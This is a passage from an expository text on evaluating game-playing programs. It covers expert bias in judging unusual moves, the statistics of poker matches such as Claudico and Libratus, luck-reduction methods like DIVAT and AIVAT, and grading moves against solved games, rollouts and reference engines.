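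The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about equally confident when judging the symbolic program, which they usually recognised, and the reward-shaping program, which they did not. Accurate and inaccurate judges looked at the same features, above all smoothness of movement, but the inaccurate ones more often took smooth movement as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move more perfectly than a person. Kasparov's suspicion of Deep Blue also rested on a belief about how computers play, but he underrated the machine.

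Strength and human likeness are different quantities, and weakening a chess program does not necessarily make it play more like a human. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs chose the same move as the human who had faced the position. They used about 500,000 positions from online games in each of nine rating bands. When they limited how far ahead the program Stockfish could search, the stronger versions predicted human moves better than the weaker ones at almost every rating level.

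The same researchers then trained a program called Maia on human games to predict the move a human would make rather than find the best one. It matched human moves much more often than Stockfish or Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, and each was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated near those it had learned from. A weak program therefore doesn't necessarily play like a human, but a program can be trained to play like humans at a chosen level.

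### Experts who miss the better move

Experts can also misjudge an unfamiliar move because they already have a familiar one in mind. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested this using a chess position with two forced wins: a five-move smothered mate, which is a famous pattern that young players learn early, and a less familiar win in three moves. The researchers asked strong players to think aloud while looking for the shortest win, with no time limit.

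Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, but many of the other players did not. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the three-move win found it. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed how many players at each level would find the three-move win in the original position.

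| Level | Found the shorter win | Experts' guess | Found it without the familiar win |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 59% | 100% |

Players ranging from about average club strength to two standard deviations above it attempted only the altered position. Comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that the familiar win had lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe another experiment that suggests why. Candidate masters said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

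Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice players as they chose a move in several positions. In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and 8 players in each group chose it. In three others it was a blunder, and none of the experts played it. Experts seem to keep looking for a better move when the familiar one fails, but to stop too early when it is good enough.

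Fixation is most likely to cause a false alarm when the customary move is decent, because a commentator who sees that it works may take the program's different move for a mistake without finding the idea behind it. Fixation could also lead a commentator to miss a real weakness, if the program chooses a customary move and the commentator approves it without noticing a better one. But none of these chess experiments asked anyone to judge a program's move. A commentator can see the program's move on the board, a clue that the experimental subjects lacked, and so may be less prone to the error. The grandmasters' success is a reason to trust the strongest judges more, but they were solving short problems with a definite answer, whereas the purpose of a Go move may become visible only a hundred moves later.

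### Evidence from outside games

People often judge a decision by its result, even when luck or later events determined that result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants and told them how each turned out. Participants rated the decision-maker's thinking more highly when the result was good, even though the decision-maker had known the same facts in either case.

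Outcome bias would lead commentators to admire a winner's odd moves and condemn a loser's. The changing opinions of AlphaGo's moves fit this pattern, but they may also have changed because later play revealed what the moves were for. A commentator who changes a verdict is learning from evidence if they have found the move's purpose, but not if they are reacting only to the program's win.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines how people react to a program's errors. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human for forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore some mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. A commentator who has seen a program blunder might likewise become too suspicious of its next unusual move.

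Both findings come from other tasks, so we don't know how large these effects are in expert game commentary. Evaluating a move also differs from choosing a forecaster, because a strong player can calculate the move's consequences. A strong program's reputation can also push opinion in the machine's favor, as Campbell and Greengard thought had happened when Kasparov resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue. People may judge a machine too harshly or too leniently depending on what they have recently seen it do.

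### How to measure bias against a program's moves

The Hanabi participants knew that their partner was a program, but not which one. The two experiments therefore cannot show whether participants would have rated a human partner higher for the same moves. To find out, researchers would need to attribute the same move to different players.

Researchers could start with positions from unpublished games in which a strong human and a program chose different moves. Each rater would see a position and one of the two moves, randomly labeled as a program's or a human professional's. A third group of raters would see no label. No rater would see the same move twice, but every move would appear under every label across all raters. Hiding the rest of the game and its result would prevent outcome bias.

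The question to the raters matters too. "Is this a good move?" invites one person to think about territory and another about safety. Asking how many percentage points of win probability the move gives up, compared with the best alternative, sets the same standard for everyone. The effect of the label on a move is then:

label effect = average loss estimated under the program label − average loss estimated under the human label

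A positive value means that raters judge the move more harshly when they believe a program played it. Since the move is identical and the labels are randomly assigned, neither the move's quality nor its strangeness can explain a consistent difference.

A label effect can change raters' verdicts without making them less accurate overall. To measure accuracy, researchers need independent grades for the moves, from a solved game or a much stronger program. Suppose raters condemn 30% of the sound moves and 60% of the bad ones under the human label, and 45% and 75% under the program label. The program label raises the rate of false alarms by 15 percentage points and lowers the rate of missed weaknesses by the same amount. The gap between the two condemnation rates is 30 points under both labels, so by this measure the raters are stricter with programs but just as good at telling good moves from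 bad.

The same experiment could measure how much unfamiliarity affects raters' judgments. A model trained on human games, such as Maia, can estimate how likely a human would be to play each move. If raters give lower marks to improbable moves than to common moves of the same graded quality, they are penalising moves for being unfamiliar. Maia was trained on games by players well below professional level, so a study of professionals would need a model of stronger players.

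Hiding the source completely may be impossible, because an expert might recognise a program's style however the moves are labelled. At the end, the researchers should ask each rater which moves they thought a program had played. The labels would have little effect on raters who did not believe them, even if those raters were strongly biased against programs.

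## Match results and the part played by luck

A match score does not depend on anyone's opinion of a move, so it avoids the biases of human judges. Over enough games for luck to even out, it shows which player does better against the other under the conditions of that match. But the score combines the effects of everything a program did. Because a program can win despite a bad habit or lose despite a good one, the score alone does not show which habits helped and which hurt.

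Luck affects poker results so much that even a long match may not show which player is better. Billings ran 100,000-game matches between two crude programs, one that always calls and one that always raises, which are exactly equal in skill against each other. Over a stretch of 10,000 games in one match, a program won 0.25 small bets a game entirely by luck, about four times the gap Billings would expect between a professional and a mediocre player. A small bet is the standard stake in the early betting rounds of limit poker, where the rules fix the size of every bet.

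### Whether Claudico lost or tied

In April and May 2015, four leading professionals (Doug Polk, Jason Les, Dong Kim and Bjorn Li) played Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at their speciality, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Players bet before the first three public cards (the flop) are dealt, then again after the flop and after each of the last two cards. They can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which were 50 and 100 chips in this match.

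Each professional played 20,000 hands, and together they finished 732,713 chips ahead. That is 7,327 big blinds over 80,000 hands, or 9.16 per 100 hands. The university and the casino that hosted the match announced a "statistical tie" in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). Polk disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) that he didn't think the developers would have called it a tie if the result had gone the other way.

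The answer depends on how much the result of a single hand varies. If its standard deviation is s big blinds and the hands are independent, then:

standard error per 100 hands = 100 × s / √80,000 ≈ 0.354s

Researchers usually call a lead statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, because luck alone would produce a gap that large between equal players less than 5% of the time. The professionals' lead falls short of this if the standard deviation, s, is above about 13 big blinds. Burch, Schmid and colleagues measured a standard deviation of almost exactly 13 big blinds in test games between programs in *AIVAT* (2016). The Claudico match allowed larger bets, which would raise the figure, but its scoring method removed some of the luck.

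Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, reported that the humans' lead was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*). If he used the usual two-sided test, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The 95% interval for the humans' lead then has a lower end between −1.8 and 0 big blinds per 100 hands and an upper end between 18 and 20.

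"Tie" is a poor description of that interval, which includes both a tiny advantage for Claudico and a human advantage twice as large as the one observed. Calling the result a tie would require evidence that the gap was small, and this match was too short to provide it. The professionals were probably better, although the evidence was not conclusive. The Los Angeles Times noted that they won on nine of the 13 full days, but a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 13 about 13% of the time.

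*Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, also pointed out that the lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in chips bet during the match. This percentage doesn't show whether the lead was statistically significant. Suppose two people bet a dollar on each toss of a coin, and one of them wins 51% of the time. The winner's lead is 2% of the money bet, however long they play. After 100 tosses, the lead is $2 and the standard deviation is $10, so the lead could easily be luck. After a million tosses, the lead is $20,000 and the standard deviation only $1,000, so the coin is almost certainly biased.

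### Claudico's faults and its odd habits

Even a conclusive result would not have shown which of Claudico's habits were losing it chips. Its name is Latin for "I limp", and limping means only matching the big blind before the flop instead of raising. Ganzfried quotes a popular strategy book by Phil Gordon that calls limping "inevitably a losing play". Claudico limped with close to 10% of its hands. After talking to the professionals, who had analysed the hands, Ganzfried concluded that Claudico seemed to have made a profit on those hands overall.

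The profit is evidence against Gordon's rule, but it does not show that limping was the best choice, because raising with the same cards might have earned more. A loss would not have proved limping wrong either. Folding in the small blind always loses half a big blind, so limping with a hand that loses only 0.3 big blinds on average is still better than folding it. To judge the habit, an analyst has to compare limping, raising and folding with the same cards, which is possible in limit hold'em because researchers have essentially solved the game.

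Polk also criticised the size of Claudico's bets. A person might bet half or three-quarters of the pot, but Claudico sometimes bet 10% or 1,000% of it. Polk said that betting $19,000 to win $700 "just isn't something that a person would do". His comment shows that the bets were unfamiliar, but Ganzfried argued that huge bets can be correct.

He gave the example of a simplified game from a book by Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen. One player receives a winning or losing hand with equal probability and knows which it is, but the opponent does not. The pot is 1, and the first player may bet any amount up to n. In equilibrium this player bets the full n with every winning hand and with some losing hands, as bluffs. The opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + n), so that a bluff breaks even. The first player's average return is then:

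average return = ½ × (1 + n/(1 + n))

A bet equal to the pot earns 0.75 of the pot on average, and a bet ten times as large earns about 0.95. Real players are rarely certain they hold the winning hand, so many of their large bets are bad, but a bet is not a mistake just because it is large.

Claudico's large bets did have a more specific fault, which was how it chose hands to bluff with. In one hand it bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700, with three spades among the public cards and none in its own hand. Holding even a low spade would have made it less likely that the opponent had a strong flush (five cards of one suit) and could call. Claudico's procedure for the final betting round ignored this difference and grouped all the weakest hands together. Polk thought Claudico generally played best in that round, but he considered its choice of bluffing hands a significant weakness.

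The developers agreed and removed the large bets partway through the match. Afterwards Kim told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. Removing them may therefore have made the program weaker. It's hard to be sure, because a few hands with very large pots can dominate the results, and Claudico might have earned still more with better-chosen bluffs. The change also means that the final score combines results from different versions of the program.

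The clearest errors came from misjudging the size of the pot. No-limit poker is too large to solve, so the developers computed Claudico's strategy for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet a fraction x of the pot that lay between two of these sizes, A and B, Claudico treated it as one of them at random. It chose A with probability:

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

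If the opponent bet 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest available sizes were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as no bet one time in six. It could then base later decisions on a strategy meant for a smaller pot.

In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It was following a strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000. Calling was justified if Claudico would win at least about 25% of the time, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. Polk and Ganzfried reviewed the log together and agreed that the fold was reasonable for the smaller pot but a major mistake for the actual one. They based this judgment on the pot size and the chance of winning, so it would be the same even if Claudico had won the match.

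### The same habits in Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played four professionals in 2017. The match lasted 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). This time the program won by a statistically significant margin. The players completed 120,000 hands, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), which was 50% more than in the Claudico match. If the hands varied as much as before, the extra hands would reduce the standard error by only 18%, but that would have been enough to make a lead of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands significant at the 95% level.

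Libratus also often bet far more than the pot, according to Noam Brown, who worked on both programs (interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026)). It might bet all its chips into a pot of $100 or $200, and a professional with the second-best possible hand would think for five minutes. Brown said that such bets are extremely effective with the right balance of hands, and that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

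Brown was describing his own program, so his praise is not independent. But if he is right about high-stakes players, people with their own money at risk have adopted the habit, which is stronger evidence than the match score. Their adoption of it also fits Ganzfried's view that Claudico's bet sizes were less of a problem than its choice of hands, but it does not show that Claudico's own large bets were good.

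The Libratus match provides even less evidence about limping. However often Libratus limped, its overall win could not show whether it would have earned more by raising with the same cards.

### Removing some of the luck

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to play each deal twice with the hands swapped. In the Claudico match, two professionals in separate rooms played the same deals from opposite sides. Ganzfried gives the example of a human who wins $5,000 with a pair of aces against Claudico's pair of kings. If Claudico wins $10,000 with the aces against the human's partner, the two results together suggest that Claudico played better.

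In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played duplicate limit hold'em against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Laak finished $2,670 ahead and Eslami $2,275 behind. On their own, these results would make Laak look much stronger than Eslami, but the combined human lead was only $395. After 3,990 duplicated hands, there was no significant difference in skill between the humans and Polaris. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall.

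Duplicate deals leave some luck in the score. If one player folds and their counterpart does not, the later cards affect only one of the two games. Billings therefore developed DIVAT, which evaluates the players' betting decisions instead of counting the chips they won.

One of his examples shows why this is useful. Betty raises before the flop with the seven and six of hearts, a modest hand, against Alfred's ace and king. After the flop she has nothing, but she bets anyway and then calls Alfred's raise. With one card to come, she pays 2 small bets for a chance to win 12, so she needs to win at least one time in seven. The call is right if any of ten of the 44 remaining cards would win her the hand, but wrong if only the four fours would. A four comes, giving her the best possible hand, and she wins 11 small bets.

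Billings says that an average player might think Betty is a wild gambler, while an expert could judge her to be either world-class or weak. Her bluffs may be a good response to how Alfred played in earlier games, but an observer cannot tell that from a single hand.

DIVAT evaluates each betting round in three steps:

1. It works out how two straightforward players who never bluff would have bet with these cards.
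2. It estimates how much each player could expect to win or lose after that betting and after the betting that actually took place, by averaging over the cards still to come.
3. It credits the difference to the player who gained from it.

DIVAT scores Alfred 1.19 small bets ahead in the hand against Betty, although he lost 11. Most of his loss came from the lucky four, which DIVAT does not count against him.

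DIVAT's first step uses a crude standard of play but applies it to both players. Other researchers proved that the DIVAT score has the same long-run average as the chips won. Billings tested DIVAT on two poker programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, which played 400,000 deals from both sides.

| Score | Standard deviation per deal (small bets) | Deals needed to show PsOpti4's advantage with 95% confidence |
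|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 4.75 | 7,260 |
| DIVAT | 1.93 | 1,200 |
| Chips won, duplicate deals | 1.64 | 870, each played twice |
| DIVAT, duplicate deals | 1.18 | 450, each played twice |

DIVAT can also indicate roughly where a program is losing. PsOpti4 gained nothing before the flop, where both programs used the same strategy, and about 0.045, 0.035 and 0.031 small bets a game in the three later rounds. This breakdown can mislead, because a player may accept a small loss early in a hand to induce a larger mistake later. Billings therefore considers the total more meaningful than the results for separate rounds.

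### Gautam Rao's 7,030 hands

Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, played 7,030 hands of limit hold'em against PsOpti1, an earlier program in the same series. He won 0.048 small bets a hand, but by DIVAT's measure his advantage was 0.011, less than a quarter as much. Neither figure is statistically significant, because the standard errors are about 0.069 for his winnings and 0.025 for the DIVAT figure.

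Rao began very aggressively. PsOpti1 called to the end with hands as weak as a jack or queen high, and won many hands by catching his bluffs. Billings says such calls would be foolish against most opponents but were appropriate against Rao's style. A commentator who knew only the usual advice could easily have mistaken them for a weakness.

Rao's later play was close to break-even according to DIVAT, although he appeared to be winning comfortably. He then lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, almost entirely through bad luck by the same analysis, and eventually stopped to reconsider. His decision to play less aggressively still seems to have been right, even though he kept losing for a while afterward.

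Billings interprets the DIVAT results as evidence that a human expert gradually learned to exploit the program. That is plausible, but the estimates for these shorter phases are less certain than the overall result. Over 1,000 hands, DIVAT's standard error is still about 0.07 small bets a hand, several times Rao's estimated advantage for the whole match.

### Correcting for the program's own random choices

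A good poker player has to randomise, for example by bluffing with only some weak hands. A bluff that happens to face a strong hand loses chips even if the player bluffs at the right frequency, and DIVAT counts that loss against the player. Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, can remove much of this luck because researchers know how likely their program is to make each choice.

AIVAT's basic correction offsets the luck of the cards. Suppose the next card has a one in five chance of helping the program, and a rough estimate is that the program will win 40 chips on average if it does and lose 5 if it doesn't. Before the card appears, the program's expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 4 chips. AIVAT therefore subtracts 36 chips from the result if the good card comes and adds 9 if it doesn't. This reduces the swings in the results, and it favours neither side because the corrections average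 zero (0.2 × −36 + 0.8 × 9).

AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's random choices. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held while betting the same way, because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted no differently. Researchers do not need to know the opponent's strategy, and poor estimates make the method less effective but do not bias it.

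In no-limit test games, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds a hand to about 4, so a match needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. A similar reduction in the Claudico match would have cut the standard error to about 1.4 big blinds per 100 hands. A lead of 9.16 would then have been conclusive, although correcting for luck might have changed the lead itself.

*DeepStack* (2017) used AIVAT, which corrects for luck, to evaluate a no-limit poker program against 33 professionals, each asked to play 3,000 hands. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before the correction and 48.6 after it. Eleven players finished all their hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizeable margin. Without a correction for luck, a lead of that size would need about 260,000 hands to reach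 significance, given a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Variance reduction makes a match result more precise, but the result still applies only to the players in that match. Billings warns that beating PsOpti6 does not make PsOpti4 the better program overall, because poker results are often non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

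His earlier matches between programs contain a milder example. Aadapti beat Poki by 0.550 small bets a game, far more than the match's margin of error. Yet Aadapti did worse than Poki against a third program, PsOpti1, which beat Poki by 0.047 and Aadapti by 0.251. The scores against PsOpti1 gave the wrong order because Poki and Aadapti had different weaknesses.

A rating system such as Elo gives each player one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games and B beats C in 70%. Each result corresponds to a gap of 147 Elo points, so A should be 294 points above C and win about 84% of their games. If C instead beats A 70% of the time, no set of ratings can fit all three results. When each pair has played equally often, the best fit gives all three players the same rating and wrongly predicts an even contest in every pairing.

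The choice of opponents also affects ratings. If the organisers add several programs that play like B, A's rating will rise even though its play has not changed. A habit that makes a program lose badly to one rare opponent may barely affect its rating. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), the best three poker programs in a 2016 competition beat one another by less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands, yet opponents built to exploit such programs could win far more. A table of every pairing's result, with its margin of error, shows differences that cannot be seen in a single rating.

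### Short matches between language models

Chess has no cards or dice, but language models often choose their answers partly at random, so they may play differently each time. A small sample of games can mislead in chess too. When two equally strong models play four games without a draw, there is a one in eight chance that the same model wins all four. A model that scores 55%, again with no draws, needs about 380 games for that score to differ significantly from 50%.

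For ordinary tests of language models, Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends reporting the standard error with every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Organisers can do the same for matches, but the calculation assumes the games are independent. If two models keep repeating the same opening and the same mistake, 100 games may contain little more information than a handful. Varying the starting positions and having each model play both sides of every position makes the sample more informative.

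## Checking single moves against solved games, play-outs and stronger programs

In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, beat the newly crowned world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner went through the games and concluded that Villa had played better. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time, while the program had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game to world-class players.

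Grading moves one at a time removes much of the luck and shows where a player goes wrong, but the grades are only as accurate as the method used to produce them. The most reliable method is to check moves against an exact solution, which exists only for some games and for the final stages of others. Play-outs are the next most reliable because each one ends in an actual result, but their accuracy depends on the skill of the player making the moves. A reference engine usually gives only an estimate, but it can grade any position in seconds.

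### Positions with a known answer

Researchers solve the end of a game by working backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move can take them all and win. With three left, either choice leaves the opponent one or two counters, so the player to move loses against correct play. With four left, taking one counter wins and taking two loses.

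Chess endgame tables, or tablebases, rely on the same reasoning. A computer lists every arrangement of a few pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

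Experts misjudged one of these endings, two bishops against a knight, for more than a century. They believed the defender could draw by reaching a position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz analysed in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the whole ending and found that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take up to 66 moves. A commentator in 1980 who watched a program play on with the bishops for 50 moves would probably have criticised it for not treating the ending as a draw.

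In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) graded human chess moves with tables that solve all positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments.

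The difficulty of the position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Tournament players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the legal moves were blunders than online players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. A program's blunder count therefore means little until researchers compare it with other players' results in equally dangerous positions.

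In a few common positions, stronger online players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the stronger players were not taking a risk to get a better result. The games were very fast, with three minutes for each player, and in most positions the stronger players blundered less often. Even so, a high rating does not guarantee better judgement of every position.

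Poker also has an exact standard, at least in its two-player limit form. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced a strategy so close to equilibrium that nobody could expect to beat it noticeably in a lifetime of play. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, but not necessarily every position that errors could produce. The computation also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage, as players already believed.

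The solution supports the common advice against limping. The dealer, who acts first before the flop, almost always raises or folds. In a comment on Sean Carroll's blog post *A Simple Form of Poker “Essentially” Solved*, a reader found one exception in the chart of that decision, which has the dealer limp very occasionally with a ten and a four of different suits.

Claudico played no-limit, where bets can be much larger, so this does not settle the argument about its limping. The chart also does not show how much a limp loses in the limit game. If the equilibrium strategy never limps with a hand, limping with it earns no more than the best alternative against an equilibrium opponent, but the difference could be tiny.

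### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

Backgammon has too many positions for a complete table, and the dice make deep search impractical because each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal plays for each. Players therefore test a move with a rollout, which *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) defines as playing a position to the end many times with different dice, using the same fixed policy for both sides. A normal win is worth one point, a gammon (when the loser has taken no checkers off the board) two, and the rare backgammon three. The average number of points is the position's equity.

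Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to estimate equity by playing itself. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the neural network so that its earlier estimates came closer to its latest one. At the end of the game, the procedure used the actual result instead of the latest estimate. One version learned from only the board position, with no human knowledge of strategy. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games. TD-Gammon became much stronger when he added the board features he had designed for Neurogammon.

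TD-Gammon played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 differently from how players customarily did. Players usually used the 1 to move a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point, which is called slotting. The opponent could hit the lone checker and send it back, but if it survived, the player could build a useful block there. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point.

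Rollouts supported TD-Gammon's choice, and tournament players who tried it did well. Within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play with these rolls, although it later came back for 2-1. The quick change is good evidence that TD-Gammon's move was not a mistake, but it doesn't show that slotting was a serious error. Slotting's return for 2-1 suggests that the two plays are close for that roll.

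A rollout by the program that proposed the move isn't fully independent evidence. If the program often fails to protect the exposed checker on the turn after slotting, its rollouts will undervalue slotting. Running more games will reduce the random error but not this bias. A better check is to repeat the rollout with a program trained differently, or to have strong humans play both sides.

TD-Gammon was still slightly behind the best players. It lost 13 points over 51 games to three top players in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a single point over 40 games against Robertie with a later version. Robertie thought that version was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players, and that it had found a few new strategies that improved on the way top humans played.

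The two weaknesses Robertie still saw were small technical errors in the endgame and small errors with the doubling cube. The cube lets a player offer to double the stakes, and an opponent who refuses loses the current stake. TD-Gammon had not learned cube strategy in training. Tesauro had instead added a formula from the 1970s that made doubling decisions from the network's equity estimates.

A later match supported Robertie's concern about the cube. In 1998 TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games. Tesauro and Davis both analysed the games extensively and concluded that TD-Gammon had possibly played at a superhuman level, apart from one terrible decision to raise the stakes to eight. That error, which was in its use of the cube rather than in its strange opening moves, lost it 0.9 points of equity and probably the match.

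### How many play-outs a disputed move needs

To compare a program's disputed move with the usual human choice, researchers can start from the same position and play each move 10,000 times. Suppose the program's move wins 52% of its games and the human move wins 50%. If the games are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 10,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0071

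The difference of 2 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. With only 1,000 games for each move, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and the same difference could easily be luck. Playing both moves with the same sequences of dice can reduce the number of games needed, as duplicate deals do in poker.

Researchers need a stricter threshold when they test many moves. If they compare 100 pairs of equally good moves, about five pairs will show a difference of more than two standard errors by chance. They should also repeat the most surprising comparisons with new dice rolls.

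Researchers also have to count the right result. In the example above, the program's move wins 52% of its games and the human move wins 50%. Suppose the program's move wins 10% of all its games by a gammon, the human move wins 16% of its games that way, and each move loses 12% of its games by a gammon.

| Move | Games won | Won by a gammon | Lost by a gammon | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's | 52% | 10% | 12% | +0.02 points |
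| Human | 50% | 16% | 12% | +0.04 points |

The program's move wins more games than the human move but fewer points. It would therefore be a small mistake in a game for money, but correct when both players need only one more point.

### Maven's simulations in Scrabble

Scrabble players form words on a board from seven letter tiles, and neither player can see the other's tiles. Brian Sheppard's program Maven chose its moves by simulation for most of the game. It picked 20 to 30 promising moves from an average of more than 700 legal ones, typically simulated 1,000 short continuations, and played the move with the best average point difference.

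Because the opponent's tiles are hidden, Maven had to deal new ones for every simulation. Pena (1999), in *Scrabble*, explains that the deals favoured well-balanced sets of letters, because strong players try to keep such letters when they choose a word. Completely random deals would have led Maven to underestimate the opponent's replies and made risky moves look safer than they were.

In a 1998 exhibition game against Adam Logan, one of the top players in North America, Maven opened with CAVY for 24 points instead of ZANY for 32. ZANY would have left it with a poor set of letters (C, T and V). Later it chose AX for 25 points over GOX for 36, a choice Sheppard called brilliant. Anyone judging by points alone would have called both moves weak. Maven won by two points, but its last word scored 100, so the result is little evidence for or against either choice.

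Analysis of all 14 games in the match found that Maven lost an average of nine points a game through errors, compared with 40 for Logan. More than half of Maven's loss came from seven missed chances to exchange tiles in the hope of a better word later. Sheppard had not yet programmed Maven to consider these "fishing" moves, so its simulations never tested them. A simulation used to check a player's moves can repeat the player's mistake if both leave out the best move.

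### How an engine grades a move

For chess and Go, reference engines have become the usual judges because they are fast enough to grade whole databases. Researchers have used KataGo to grade 5.8 million human moves, for example. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 726,120 positions from human tournaments with four chess engines. The basic calculation is:

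loss = engine's value for its own best move − engine's value after the move actually played

Chess engines express values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If an engine values a position at +50 for the player to move and at −20 for the same player after the move, the move is said to lose 70 centipawns. This loss is only an estimate, because both values are estimates.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) treats losses below 10 centipawns as negligible, 10 to 50 as minor inaccuracies, 50 to 100 as noticeable mistakes and well over 100 as blunders. But engines use different scales. Regan and colleagues found that Stockfish's values were about 1.5 times as large as those of most other programs, so a minor inaccuracy of 40 centipawns on another engine might be a noticeable mistake of 60 on Stockfish.

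The same centipawn loss can also have very different effects on the expected score. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to their tournament games, a human player's expected score is about 48% of the points, counting a draw as half, when Stockfish evaluates the position as level, and about 30% when the player is one pawn behind. A player who drops from five pawns ahead to four loses the same 100 centipawns, but the expected score falls only from 96% to 94%. A program that simplifies a winning position may therefore lose many centipawns while barely lowering its expected score.

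We can learn even less about the player from one grade. Pleiss and colleagues give an example from the Ruy López, one of the most studied chess openings. A program that picked legal moves at random chose the move Stockfish rated highest. Leela, a very strong engine, played the best-known human move, which lost 13 centipawns by Stockfish's estimate. One move is too little evidence to conclude that the random program was better, and a commentator who judges a program by one disputed move has no more than that.

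### Blind spots in the reference engine

An engine that is stronger than every human can still misjudge some positions. Awari, an African board game played with stones in pits, is a rare case where the gap between superhuman and perfect play could be measured. The best Awari programs were already far better than human players when researchers solved the game in 2002. According to Billings, the solution showed that the gap was enormous.

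An engine used to check a move will miss a real mistake if it misjudges the position in the same way as the program under test. This could happen with a kind of surrounded group that strong Go programs have misread. The risk is greatest when both programs use similar networks and training, and checking the move with several similar engines does not remove it. Researchers can test a chess engine against endgame tables, but an engine that does well with six pieces on the board may still misjudge some positions with twenty.

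Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may score one move higher than another even when both lead to the same result, with perfect play and in practice. A lower score therefore does not prove that a move was an error. Longer searches and play-outs from both moves can show whether the difference persists.

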